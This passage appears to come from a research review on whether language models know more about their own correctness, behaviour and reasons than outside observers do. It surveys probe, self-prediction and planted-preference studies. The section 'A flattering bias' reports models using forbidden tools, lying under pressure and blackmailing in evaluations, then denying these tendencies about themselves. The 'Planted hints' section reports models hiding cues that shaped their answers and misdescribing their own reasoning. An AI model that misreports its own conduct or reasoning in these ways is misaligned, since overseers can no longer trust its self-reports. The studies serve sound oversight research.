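Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the task. Liu and colleagues describe one method that turns multiple-choice questions into questions with two options.

### Asking another model

None of these scores show whether a model knows more about its own answers than an outsider does. Testing that requires comparing the model's judgments of its answers with another model's. *Generalized Correctness Models* made this comparison on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and found that Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did. The researchers fine-tuned both models on roughly 10,000 answers from each target model, marked right or wrong, then tested them on about 3,500 others, using the probability each gave to "yes" as its confidence score.

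Qwen's greater knowledge could explain its success, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. The researchers therefore ran an "answerless" version too. The model saw only the question and predicted whether the target would get it right. The table gives the AUROC2 for each combination:

| Whose correctness? | Qwen predicting | Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's, answer shown | 0.838 | 0.784 |
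| Llama's, answer shown | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| Qwen's, answerless | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's, answerless | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Averaging the two self-advantages cancels out the effect of general skill at the task, as in the earlier example with models A and B. With answers shown, Qwen's self-advantage is 0.054 and Llama's is −0.087, for an average of about −0.02. Without answers, they are 0.031 and −0.006, for an average of about 0.01. With this many questions, each AUROC2 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so neither version shows a clear advantage.

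Fine-tuning might have hidden any advantage models have in judging their own answers by teaching both models the same general rules about which questions are hard. To check, the researchers had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without fine-tuning. The 25 AUROC2 scores they report average 0.685 for models judging their own answers and 0.694 for models judging others' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it judged the other four models' answers more accurately than its own.

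Showing the answer may put a model at a disadvantage when it judges itself. If a model answers that George Orwell wrote *Brave New World*, it probably lacks the knowledge to notice the mistake. Another model is less likely to have the same gap. The comparison with answers shown therefore tests both whether a model has inside information about its answer and whether that information is more useful than a second opinion. The version without answers is a better test of inside information, although a model that knows more can still be better at recognizing hard questions.

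An observer can improve further by learning about many models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models, including itself. It scored an AUROC2 of 0.867 on its own answers, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. On Phi-3-mini, a model it had not trained on, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. Most of what these predictors learn seems to apply to models in general.

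*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result when the observer is a group of many models. The researchers picked a representative model for each of six benchmarks and asked it 20 times, at a high temperature, whether it could answer each question. In every case but one, the share of times it said yes predicted its correctness less well than the average of single yes-or-no judgments from many models. In the remaining case, the two were nearly equal. Simple classifiers given the text of the question, the answer or the model's reasoning about its confidence matched or beat the model's own judgment on three of the six benchmarks.

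In the memory study by Nelson and colleagues, a student's own feeling of knowing predicted the student's memory better than the average feeling of knowing of other people did. The result for language models may be different because the models are so alike. They learn from overlapping text and fail on many of the same questions, whereas students differ in what they have read and studied. But averaging over many models also cancels out individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over any single model. A model could therefore predict its own correctness less accurately than the average does and still have some information that the average lacks.

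### Questions on which models disagree

A small amount of private information is hard to detect when two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose a model and an observer both predict, for each of 1,000 questions, whether the model will answer correctly. On 200 of the questions, one answers correctly and the other doesn't. The model's predictions are right for 120 of these and the observer's for 100. On the other 800, where both succeed or both fail, each makes 640 correct predictions. Overall, the model's predictions are 76% accurate and the observer's are 74% accurate, so the model's advantage is 10 percentage points on the 200 questions but only 2 on all 1,000.

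*Masked by Consensus* looked for such an advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, the study trained probes to predict from hidden states whether the model would answer correctly. A "self-probe" read the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Other probes read the hidden states of a different model processing the same question, or of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers but doesn't answer questions.

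On the full test sets, self-probes had no advantage in mathematics, and in the factual tests they had an advantage only for Gemma. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting whether other models were correct, which suggests that they contain better information about questions in general.

On factual questions where the two models disagreed, however, self-probes did better than the observer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the observer and a perfect score. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

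The advantage on factual datasets is small in absolute terms. In a follow-up analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the three original models' advantages in AUROC2, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Seven of the nine advantages (three models on three datasets) were statistically significant. Qwen-3-32B had an advantage on two of the three datasets.

We can roughly estimate the probes' scores from these figures. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the best observer scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. For Llama, the best observer scored about 0.49 and the self-probe about 0.50. So on the questions chosen to reveal private knowledge, Llama's self-probe did no better than guessing, and it scored higher than the observer because the observer did slightly worse than that.

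### Is the test fair to the observer?

An observer could score below chance because of how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose the observer predicts another model's success from whether it would succeed itself. If the two models both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions, this strategy can be right 80% of the time. But it is wrong on every question where only one of them succeeds, so on those questions it does worse than random guessing.

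The probes in *Masked by Consensus* could have a milder version of this problem. They trained on all the questions, where signs that the observer would succeed helped predict that the target would too. On the disagreements, the same signs predict that the target will fail. The researchers did not retrain the probes on disagreements alone, because an observer's probe could then have done well by learning to reverse its own signal. Without that retraining, though, the observer's probe remains at a disadvantage.

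The researchers respond to a related objection, that the disagreements are just on harder questions. They argue that harder questions should lower the scores of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the observers' scores fell much further. But a reversed signal would also make the observers' scores fall further, so this reply doesn't settle the matter.

The handicap doesn't explain everything, though. A reversed signal can mislead a probe only if the observer's hidden states contain private information about its own success, beyond how hard the question is for everyone. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain such information and Llama's don't. Llama's self-probe would still beat the probe that reads Gemma's hidden states, because Gemma's signal would mislead that probe. Gemma's self-probe would also beat the probe that reads Llama's hidden states, because the signal helps predict Gemma's own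 success. A gap in both directions is therefore evidence that at least one model of the pair has private information. The factual gap appeared for every pair of the three models, which suggests that at least two of them have some. But it doesn't show which two, and it overstates how much better a model would do than an observer without the handicap.

A third model, such as Qwen, would be a fairer observer. When only one of Llama and Gemma answers a question correctly, Qwen's result matches Llama's on some questions and Gemma's on others, so it isn't systematically the opposite of either model's.

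### Facts and mathematics

The factual results suggest a fairly ordinary kind of private information. The self-probes' advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. The researchers think it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. Probes tested on versions of the questions that contained only names and nouns recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on factual questions, so much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. An outsider who knew how often each name appeared in a model's training data might be able to predict this familiarity.

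The advantage may be absent in mathematics because the probes read the model's hidden states before it began working on the problem. A factual answer is a few words long and may depend mostly on a memory the model has already retrieved by then. A mathematics solution could run to 2,048 tokens, and an error anywhere in it can make the answer wrong. The model may gain private information about its success only while working on the problem, too late for these probes to detect.

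### Probes are not self-reports

Even a clear advantage for self-probes would not show that a model can report whether it is right. The researchers train a probe on thousands of marked answers, and the probe makes the prediction without any statement from the model about its confidence. A probe can find information that has no influence on the model's statements about itself.

Models' stated judgments of their own answers seem to miss information that training can bring out. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama3-70B's probability of "yes" had an AUROC2 of 0.584 for its own MMLU answers before fine-tuning and 0.788 after. The model may have learned to report a signal it already had. It may also have learned from the marked answers which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which another model could learn too.

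It isn't always clear what information a probe is using. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from just after a model's answer. The probes predicted whether the model would endorse the answer on checking it, whether it would change the answer, and whether the new answer would be right. To check whether the probes relied on superficial features of the text, the paper also tested a classifier that used the words and lengths of the questions and answers. Its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.59, close to chance. This rules out the simplest explanations, but another language model could learn far more from the same text than a word-counting classifier can.

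In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked at cases where a model misjudged its own answer. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model had confidently endorsed above right answers that it had rejected. The probes' rankings matched the model's opinion of its answers more closely than they matched the answers' actual correctness. Such a probe does detect something about the model, but a researcher could learn much the same thing by asking the model whether it thinks its answer is right.

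## Can a model predict its own behavior better than another model can?

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it to predict what it will do on a prompt, then running it on that prompt and comparing its behavior with the prediction. Asking the model whether its answers are right also tests its knowledge of the world, so a model could know itself perfectly and still misjudge them.

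In 2024, Binder and colleagues designed what has become the standard test of this kind. They ask a model to predict a property of the response it would give to a prompt. For example, they ask what the second character of its response to "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" would be. In a separate conversation, they give the model the prompt alone, at temperature 0. If it answers "Togo", the correct prediction is "o".

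The question is about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. Other properties included whether the model would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business options.

### Training two predictors on the same facts

Without special training, the models predicted their own behavior poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%, about what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on the same properties in new datasets. Accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

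This improvement doesn't show privileged access, since the examples contain a lot of information about the model's habits that anyone could learn. The researchers therefore fine-tuned other models on the same examples. These cross-predictors learned what the first model had done and then predicted what it would do on the new datasets:

| Whose behavior? | GPT-4o predicting | Llama 70B predicting |
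|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 70B's | 31.8% | 48.5% |

GPT-4o predicted its own behavior 12.8 percentage points more accurately than Llama did, and Llama beat GPT-4o by 16.7 points at predicting Llama's behavior, for an average advantage of about 15 points. A difference in general ability can't explain why each model was better at predicting itself. GPT-4 also predicted its own behavior better than other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

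The cross-predictors may have needed more examples to learn about an unfamiliar model, but in a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The self-predictors also learned something about how likely the model was to give different answers, even though their training examples showed only its most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated prediction for the second character would put 70% on "a". For Llama on a task with sequences of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while a cross-predictor reduced it only to 21.3. The effect was smaller for Llama on other properties.

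### Changing the behavior

A self-predictor might have memorized facts about itself during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict itself, then fine-tuned it again on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which were hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o answered some other prompts. If the model had only memorized its habits, its predictions for those prompts should have matched its old answers.

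Instead, they matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence. This check had no outside observer, and the second round of training may have shifted the model's answers and predictions in the same general direction. For instance, a model that has learned to give more cautious business advice may also predict more cautious answers to hypothetical questions about business. Its predictions would then improve even though they didn't depend on what it would say to the particular prompt.

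### Where the advantage disappears

The fine-tuned models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation. As it processes the hypothetical question, it computes which word it would output and then finds that word's second character, before writing anything. A network might be able to do this for one word but not for a whole review. Singh and colleagues accept that an outsider can't recover such a simulated answer from the prompt.

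On some tasks, self-predictors did well but had no advantage over other models. One task was predicting whether the model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction with 76.5% accuracy. The training also didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks such as coordinating with a copy of oneself.

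Binder and colleagues admit that the tasks where they found an advantage have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of the model's answer can run the model.

### The advantage of being similar

A model may predict itself better than it predicts other models without having any special knowledge of itself. Suppose model A learned mostly from British text and model B mostly from American text. A tends to write "at the weekend", and when asked whether that or "on the weekend" is better English, it chooses "at the weekend" because its training text included British grammar lessons. This answer matches A's habits better than it matches B's, but A didn't use any information about its habits to produce it. The answer would match the habits of a third model trained on the same British text just as well.

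Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge beyond this effect in their study of linguistic knowledge. They tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that model A gives to the two sentences:

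$$\Delta\text{Direct}_A = \log P_A(S_1) - \log P_A(S_2)$$

The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model a question such as which of two sentences is better English. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences. The analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because very easy pairs can't reveal self-knowledge.

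For every combination of two models, the researchers then calculated how well A's replies correlated with B's direct preferences, including the cases where A and B were the same model. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A=B]$$

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access to their own preferences, $\beta_2$ should be positive.

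The researchers measured the similarity between two models by how closely their direct preferences correlated. They also ranked pairs of models by how closely they were related. Versions of the same model that had started training from different random numbers ranked closest, followed by versions with and without instruction training, other models in the same family, and unrelated models.

A model's replies fitted its own preferences about as well as they fitted those of closely related models. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, and the difference in correlation was just .03. After controlling for similarity, the same-model effect was smaller than expected.

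In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words should come next, using 4,000 items from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences had no right answer, so models couldn't agree just because they had all learned it. Models still had no extra advantage in predicting their own behavior, even among the largest ones.

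This is good evidence that the replies didn't draw on the probabilities a model uses when it writes, but weaker evidence that models can't report those probabilities, because the questions were about English rather than the model. A person who says "ain't" every day may still call it bad English if asked. The correlations were also low, never above .25, which made a same-model effect hard to detect.

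### Could similarity explain Binder's result?

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team found an advantage because it fine-tuned the models to predict themselves and didn't control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways. If a predictor starts by working out its own answer to the prompt, GPT-4o will often start from the wrong word when predicting Llama. More examples of Llama's behavior may not fix this, which would explain why GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving.

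However, a model that simulates its own answer still has an advantage over most outside predictors. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey concludes from the two papers that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. He doesn't think the results show that models are aware of their own processing.

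A close relative of the target model would be a better cross-predictor. Researchers could train two versions of a model from different random starting points, fine-tune both to predict the first version's behavior, and score them on prompts that the two versions answer differently. If the first version still predicted itself better, overall similarity between predictor and target would be a much less convincing explanation.

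*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports another positive result with the same weakness. The models, which were not fine-tuned for the tasks, had to predict one of the first ten words of their answer, predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar questions had produced a given response, and guess a secret word from clues. On average, models did better with their own behavior than other models did (p = 0.021). But similarity between copies of a model could produce this advantage. In the clue task, for example, a fresh copy of the model that wrote the clues shares its associations, so it may find the clues easier without knowing anything about itself.

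*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) fine-tuned a separate "observer" from an existing assistant's parameters. The observer outperformed external models trained on the same data about the assistant's behavior. According to the paper, privileged access likely contributed to this advantage, but the result doesn't show whether the observer can report internal states that the outputs don't reflect.

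A model can also seem to have self-knowledge when it is only matching its own writing style. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) had models predict which considerations their forecasts would depend on. The model that listed the considerations found in the forecasts could differ from the one that made them, which separated the benefit of predicting one's own forecasts from the benefit of matching a list written in one's own style. Each benefit averaged about one percentage point, and the first was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons. Changing which model wrote the list moved the scores by 6 to 14 points.

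(Experiments on predicting the effect of prompt edits have mostly found no self-advantage either, even after training. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), cross-trained models did as well as self-trained ones, and Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found no consistent advantage.)

### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

The second character of an answer is less important than whether a model tends to lie or misuse tools. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict such tendencies between June and August 2026. They measured behavior on nine evaluations:

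- how an applicant's demographics affect decisions such as whether to grant a loan
- accuracy on exam questions in 57 subjects
- how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees
- how often it picks an exam answer that it believes is wrong but that earns more points
- how often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- how often it breaks company policy as an airline's customer service agent
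- how often it passes those airline customers on to a human
- how often it lies under pressure about something it believes
- how often it takes harmful actions such as blackmail in scenarios where its goals are under threat

The study had twelve entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation covers several conditions, such as the exam subjects. A model might give up correct answers 10% of the time in chemistry and 40% in law. The model predicts a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero, because its predictions don't show where the behavior is more common.

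The researchers varied what the model knew and whom the question was about. In one version, the model saw only a description of the situation. In the "item-informed" version, it saw the exact test questions, one at a time, and the researchers averaged its predictions. Either version could ask about "you" or about capable AI agents in general. The average correlations were:

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
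|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 |

Seeing the questions helped a lot, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between the item-informed versions was −.03 in a paired comparison, with a 95% confidence interval from −.10 to .03. The model's own answers were also less useful than the other models' predictions about themselves, whose average had a correlation of .35 with the target model's behavior.

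Averaging gives the other models an advantage, so a one-to-one comparison is more informative. The researchers took each model's predictions about itself and checked whose behavior they fitted. The average correlation was .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with the behavior of others, for a self-advantage of only .02. (This comparison leaves out constant predictions, which is why the first figure is higher than .24.)

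Similar behavior across models can't fully explain this, because the models differed considerably in how demographics affected their decisions. On that evaluation, the item-informed questions about "you" and about AI agents still both scored .26.

Seeing their own record didn't give models an advantage either. When they read their measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest, their predictions correlated with the actual rates at .19. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside analyst, reached .28 with the same record. That difference might just reflect the analyst's skill, so six models each read every model's record. Their predictions correlated at .24 when they read their own record and .25 when they read another model's.

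Earlier in the project, models seemed to have a self-advantage of .21 on the forbidden-tool evaluation and .17 on the exam questions. The researchers wrote down their expectations before scoring a separate set of test conditions, where the figures fell to −.11 and .03. Without this second set, they might have reported what was probably noise as self-knowledge.

The evidence is strongest for the five evaluations whose exact questions fully define the situation. In the others, the model saw only the start of a long interaction, and some of these evaluations had as few as seven test conditions. Poor predictions in them may reflect the difficulty of predicting many steps of a conversation.

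### A flattering bias

The word "you" did affect the predictions. On six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. For accuracy on exam questions, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher than AI agents in general. (Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it was not one of their planned tests.)

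Models were especially unlikely to predict serious misbehavior. In every condition, every model flatly denied that it would use forbidden tools. On average, their predictions were 42 points below the measured rates.

The models seem to have treated questions about themselves as questions about how they should behave. A typical reply was "I would not", with a prediction of exactly 0%. When asked about a typical AI assistant, the same model might give a high estimate and discuss how training makes assistants defer to confident users. Across individual test questions, a model predicted exactly 0% for itself and more for AI in general in 27% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3%.

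Telling a model more about how the researchers measured the behavior could strengthen the denial. When the instructions described only the general situation, a small Gemini model predicted on average that it would pick the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When they spelled out what this meant, its average prediction fell to zero.

The models may have been able to report their tendencies accurately but not done so. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey method for sensitive topics. They showed six models lists of behaviors and asked only how many of them each model would do. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of its rate without asking about it directly. The estimates had a correlation of .00 with actual behavior on the four evaluations tested. Rephrasing the question in slang, with a reassurance that models do this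 all the time, helped one model on one evaluation but not the others.

People have a similar bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes research in which people overestimated how generous they would be but predicted other people's generosity quite accurately. Peers also predicted students' exam scores less optimistically and more accurately than the students did. But outsiders can also be too optimistic. The paper itself studies online prediction markets, which overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

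A question about AI agents in general is therefore at least as useful for predicting a model's behavior as a question about that model, and its answer is less biased. But both kinds of question predicted behavior less well than the average measured behavior of other models, which had a correlation of .53 with the target model's behavior, about twice that of the best question.

### Do more capable models know themselves better?

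Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-prediction with scale. On the four evaluations they used for this comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was .02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones, with a confidence interval from −.12 to .17. Item-informed predictions scored .36 for frontier models and .32 for smaller ones. Where reasoning improved these predictions, it also improved predictions about AI agents in general.

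The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. Across all twelve entries, higher exam accuracy tended to go with more accurate self-reports (r = .48), though this could be chance (p ≈ .12). Some frontier models were impossible to score on the evaluations of serious misbehavior because they never misbehaved in any condition.

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models on related tasks. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 estimated how long they would take to complete 222 tasks. All three models' median estimate was 15 minutes, but their actual median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. The matching estimates are consistent with the models sharing a general idea of how long such tasks take. However, their estimates could still differ on individual tasks, and a proper test of self-knowledge would also have each model estimate the others' times.

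In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast the results. A model that saw only the original paper and the experiment plans forecast the results about equally well. The Brier scores differed by 0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. This is only indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because the results depend on the world as well as the agent.

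### Training changes the target

Models that don't know their own tendencies may be able to learn them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often the models answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested whether each model could predict, for 40 new categories of question, how much more often it affirms a behavior when doing so requires saying "yes" than when it requires saying "no".

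All four models improved, but the training also changed their behavior. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of .95 with its old behavior and .85 with its new behavior. For Llama-3.3-70B, which changed the most, the figures were .74 and .93. Researchers who score a model only against the records it was trained on may therefore misjudge how well it predicts its current behavior. They have to measure its behavior again, and retraining it on the new records may change that behavior once more.

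Training can also make a model easier for other models to predict. On the demographic evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by .22, while the correlation between its behavior and the average of other models rose by .13. This suggests that more than half of the gain came from Llama becoming more typical. The remaining .09 or so may be self-knowledge. Gemma's remaining gains from similar training were larger, but no model improved consistently across the evaluations.

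### One answer or many

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training, with 30,000 questions about properties of single answers. It worked well for single answers but did almost nothing for predictions of how often the model would do something:

| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation for rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 |
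| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 |

(These figures confirm that training improves self-prediction. They don't confirm the self-advantage, which requires a cross-predictor.)

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the two tasks require different information. When a model reads a prompt, its hidden states already contain much of what determines the next word, so training only has to teach it to report a property of that word. The rate at which it gives up correct answers in chemistry is not represented in the same way. To work it out, the model would have to simulate many chemistry questions, its answers and the user's objections, and count how often it gave in. Otherwise it would need a record of its past behavior, which ordinary training doesn't reward it for keeping. Researchers could test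 this hypothesis by using a probe to look for these rates in a model's hidden states.

This explanation can reconcile much of the evidence. Binder's models had an advantage when predicting one property of one short answer, while the models that had to estimate their general tendencies from a description had none. It explains the item-informed results less well. There, the model still had almost no self-advantage, even though it saw one test question at a time and the researchers did the averaging, so it didn't have to estimate a rate across many situations.

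This may be partly because these models had no training in self-prediction. Binder's models also did poorly without it. But Binder's training didn't consistently improve item-informed predictions, which rose from .45 to .50 for Llama and fell from .40 to .33 for DeepSeek. The type of behavior probably matters too. Whether a model will give in to a user depends on what happens after its first answer, and Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage for this even with training. The best-supported advantage is therefore narrow. After training, a model can predict simple properties of its next few words better than an unrelated model can.

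One finding suggests how a model might have private information without self-knowledge. In an early round of the exam evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions and asked them to predict the scores of other models by name. The predictions correlated at .21 with the named model's scores and at .28 with the predictor's own. Reading a question seems to give a model some idea of how it would answer, and this affects its prediction no matter which model's score it is predicting.

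### Predicting the next session

None of these models could remember their earlier behavior when predicting themselves, unless researchers showed them a record. Under a proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers would instead test a model with lasting memory over several sessions. The model would predict, for example, which of two options it will choose in a later session, or whether it will change its position under pressure. Outside observers would make the same predictions from transcripts of its earlier sessions, and would see more of that history than the model remembers. Later, the researchers would create the situations and compare the two sets of predictions. They would also score the model's confidence with meta-d'.

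Its authors give the model about a 65% chance of beating the observers, but the experiment has not been run. They also say that research on language models lacks outside observers, based on a review of posts under one tag on the forum, 22 of which were about language models. The papers above do use outside observers.

Giving the observers extra history would make the result more convincing if the model still predicted its own behavior better, because its advantage couldn't come from better records. If the observers did better, their extra history might be the only reason, so the result would be harder to interpret. The researchers would also have to use the same version of the model throughout and hide its predictions from it, since it could otherwise make them come true by following them.

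The observers should include a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy reads the transcripts and predicts as well as the original, the original gained no advantage from its memory. Both could still beat every other observer because they would react to the new situation in the same way.

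## Do a model's reasons for its choices reveal more than an outsider could guess?

Researchers can check a model's prediction of its next answer by running the model. The reason a model gives for an answer is harder to check because it is a claim about what caused the answer, and a transcript doesn't show causes. Researchers have to introduce a cause themselves, so that they know the right explanation in advance, or change part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

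### Planted hints

A common test is to put a cue in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these tests. In one, Turpin and colleagues wrote sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and defended whichever option they had picked.

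In another study, Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Models also give false accounts of their reasoning when nobody has planted an influence on their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Anyone who learned addition at school would have guessed the same method. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people's explanations of their own reasoning will match what an outsider would guess.

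A model that doesn't mention a hint may still be able to report it, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that these tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. But a model that always said the hint influenced it would get a perfect score even if it had no self-knowledge, so a fair test also needs cases where the hint made no difference.

In *Would this change your answer?*, users described a moral conflict, gave their own opinion and asked for a verdict, and the model agreed with them. In half of the cases, it would usually have given a different verdict without the opinion. In the other half, the opinion hardly mattered. When researchers asked Qwen3-8B to explain its verdict, it named the user's opinion in 1% of cases of each kind. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider, named it in 100% of each. Neither model's explanations helped distinguish the cases where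 the opinion mattered from those where it hardly did.

### Planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted causes that nobody could guess. They made up choices for 100 characters, each choosing between options of a single kind. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The character always takes the option with the higher weighted total, so a negative weight on ceiling height means Macbeth prefers lower ceilings.

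The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, using training data that never mentioned the weights. Then they had the models make new choices for the characters and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character faced with two options and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models didn't state a choice or see any earlier ones, so they couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their own behavior. These are the correlations between the reports and the learned weights:

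| Who reported the weights? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any of this training | .10 | −.01 |
| The model trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after practice at reporting weights | .74 | .75 |

The random weights rule out the explanation that Nisbett and Wilson favored for people. In the job-candidate experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants and strangers could draw on the same beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent. Here, Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo as a large one, so knowing what buyers usually want is no help. The original models had all the general knowledge of the trained ones, and their guesses were almost worthless. (The .10 for GPT-4o may reflect some of its original tastes surviving the training.)

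For the models trained only on choices, the self-advantage over this observer is .44 for GPT-4o and .51 for GPT-4o-mini. But the observer had no information about the characters' choices. Someone who had seen Macbeth's choices could have estimated his weights with a regression, as the researchers did. The experiment didn't include a fairer observer, which would be a different model that had trained on the same choices or had them in its prompt. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' reports are about as accurate as the best found for people. But the people choosing homes were also more accurate than strangers who had seen their choices, and the models had no equivalent comparison.

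It is also unclear whether the reports describe the model or Macbeth. A model that has read many of Macbeth's choices may be able to describe his tastes as it would a fictional character's, without examining what drives its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, and note that training on the choices may have taught them to report accurately as a side effect. Such training doesn't automatically make reports accurate, though. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a Qwen3 model's choices already followed the planted weights closely (.82) when its reports were still poor (.25).

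The researchers had the models practice reporting the planted weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models can't simply have memorized the answers. Practice also helped with 100 new characters for whom there was no training at all, raising the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This generalization could make the training useful, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the new weights weren't random. GPT-4o chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean based on assumptions about his tastes, and it can use the same assumptions to guess the weights. Another model with similar assumptions might guess them just as well.

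### Explanations that help someone predict

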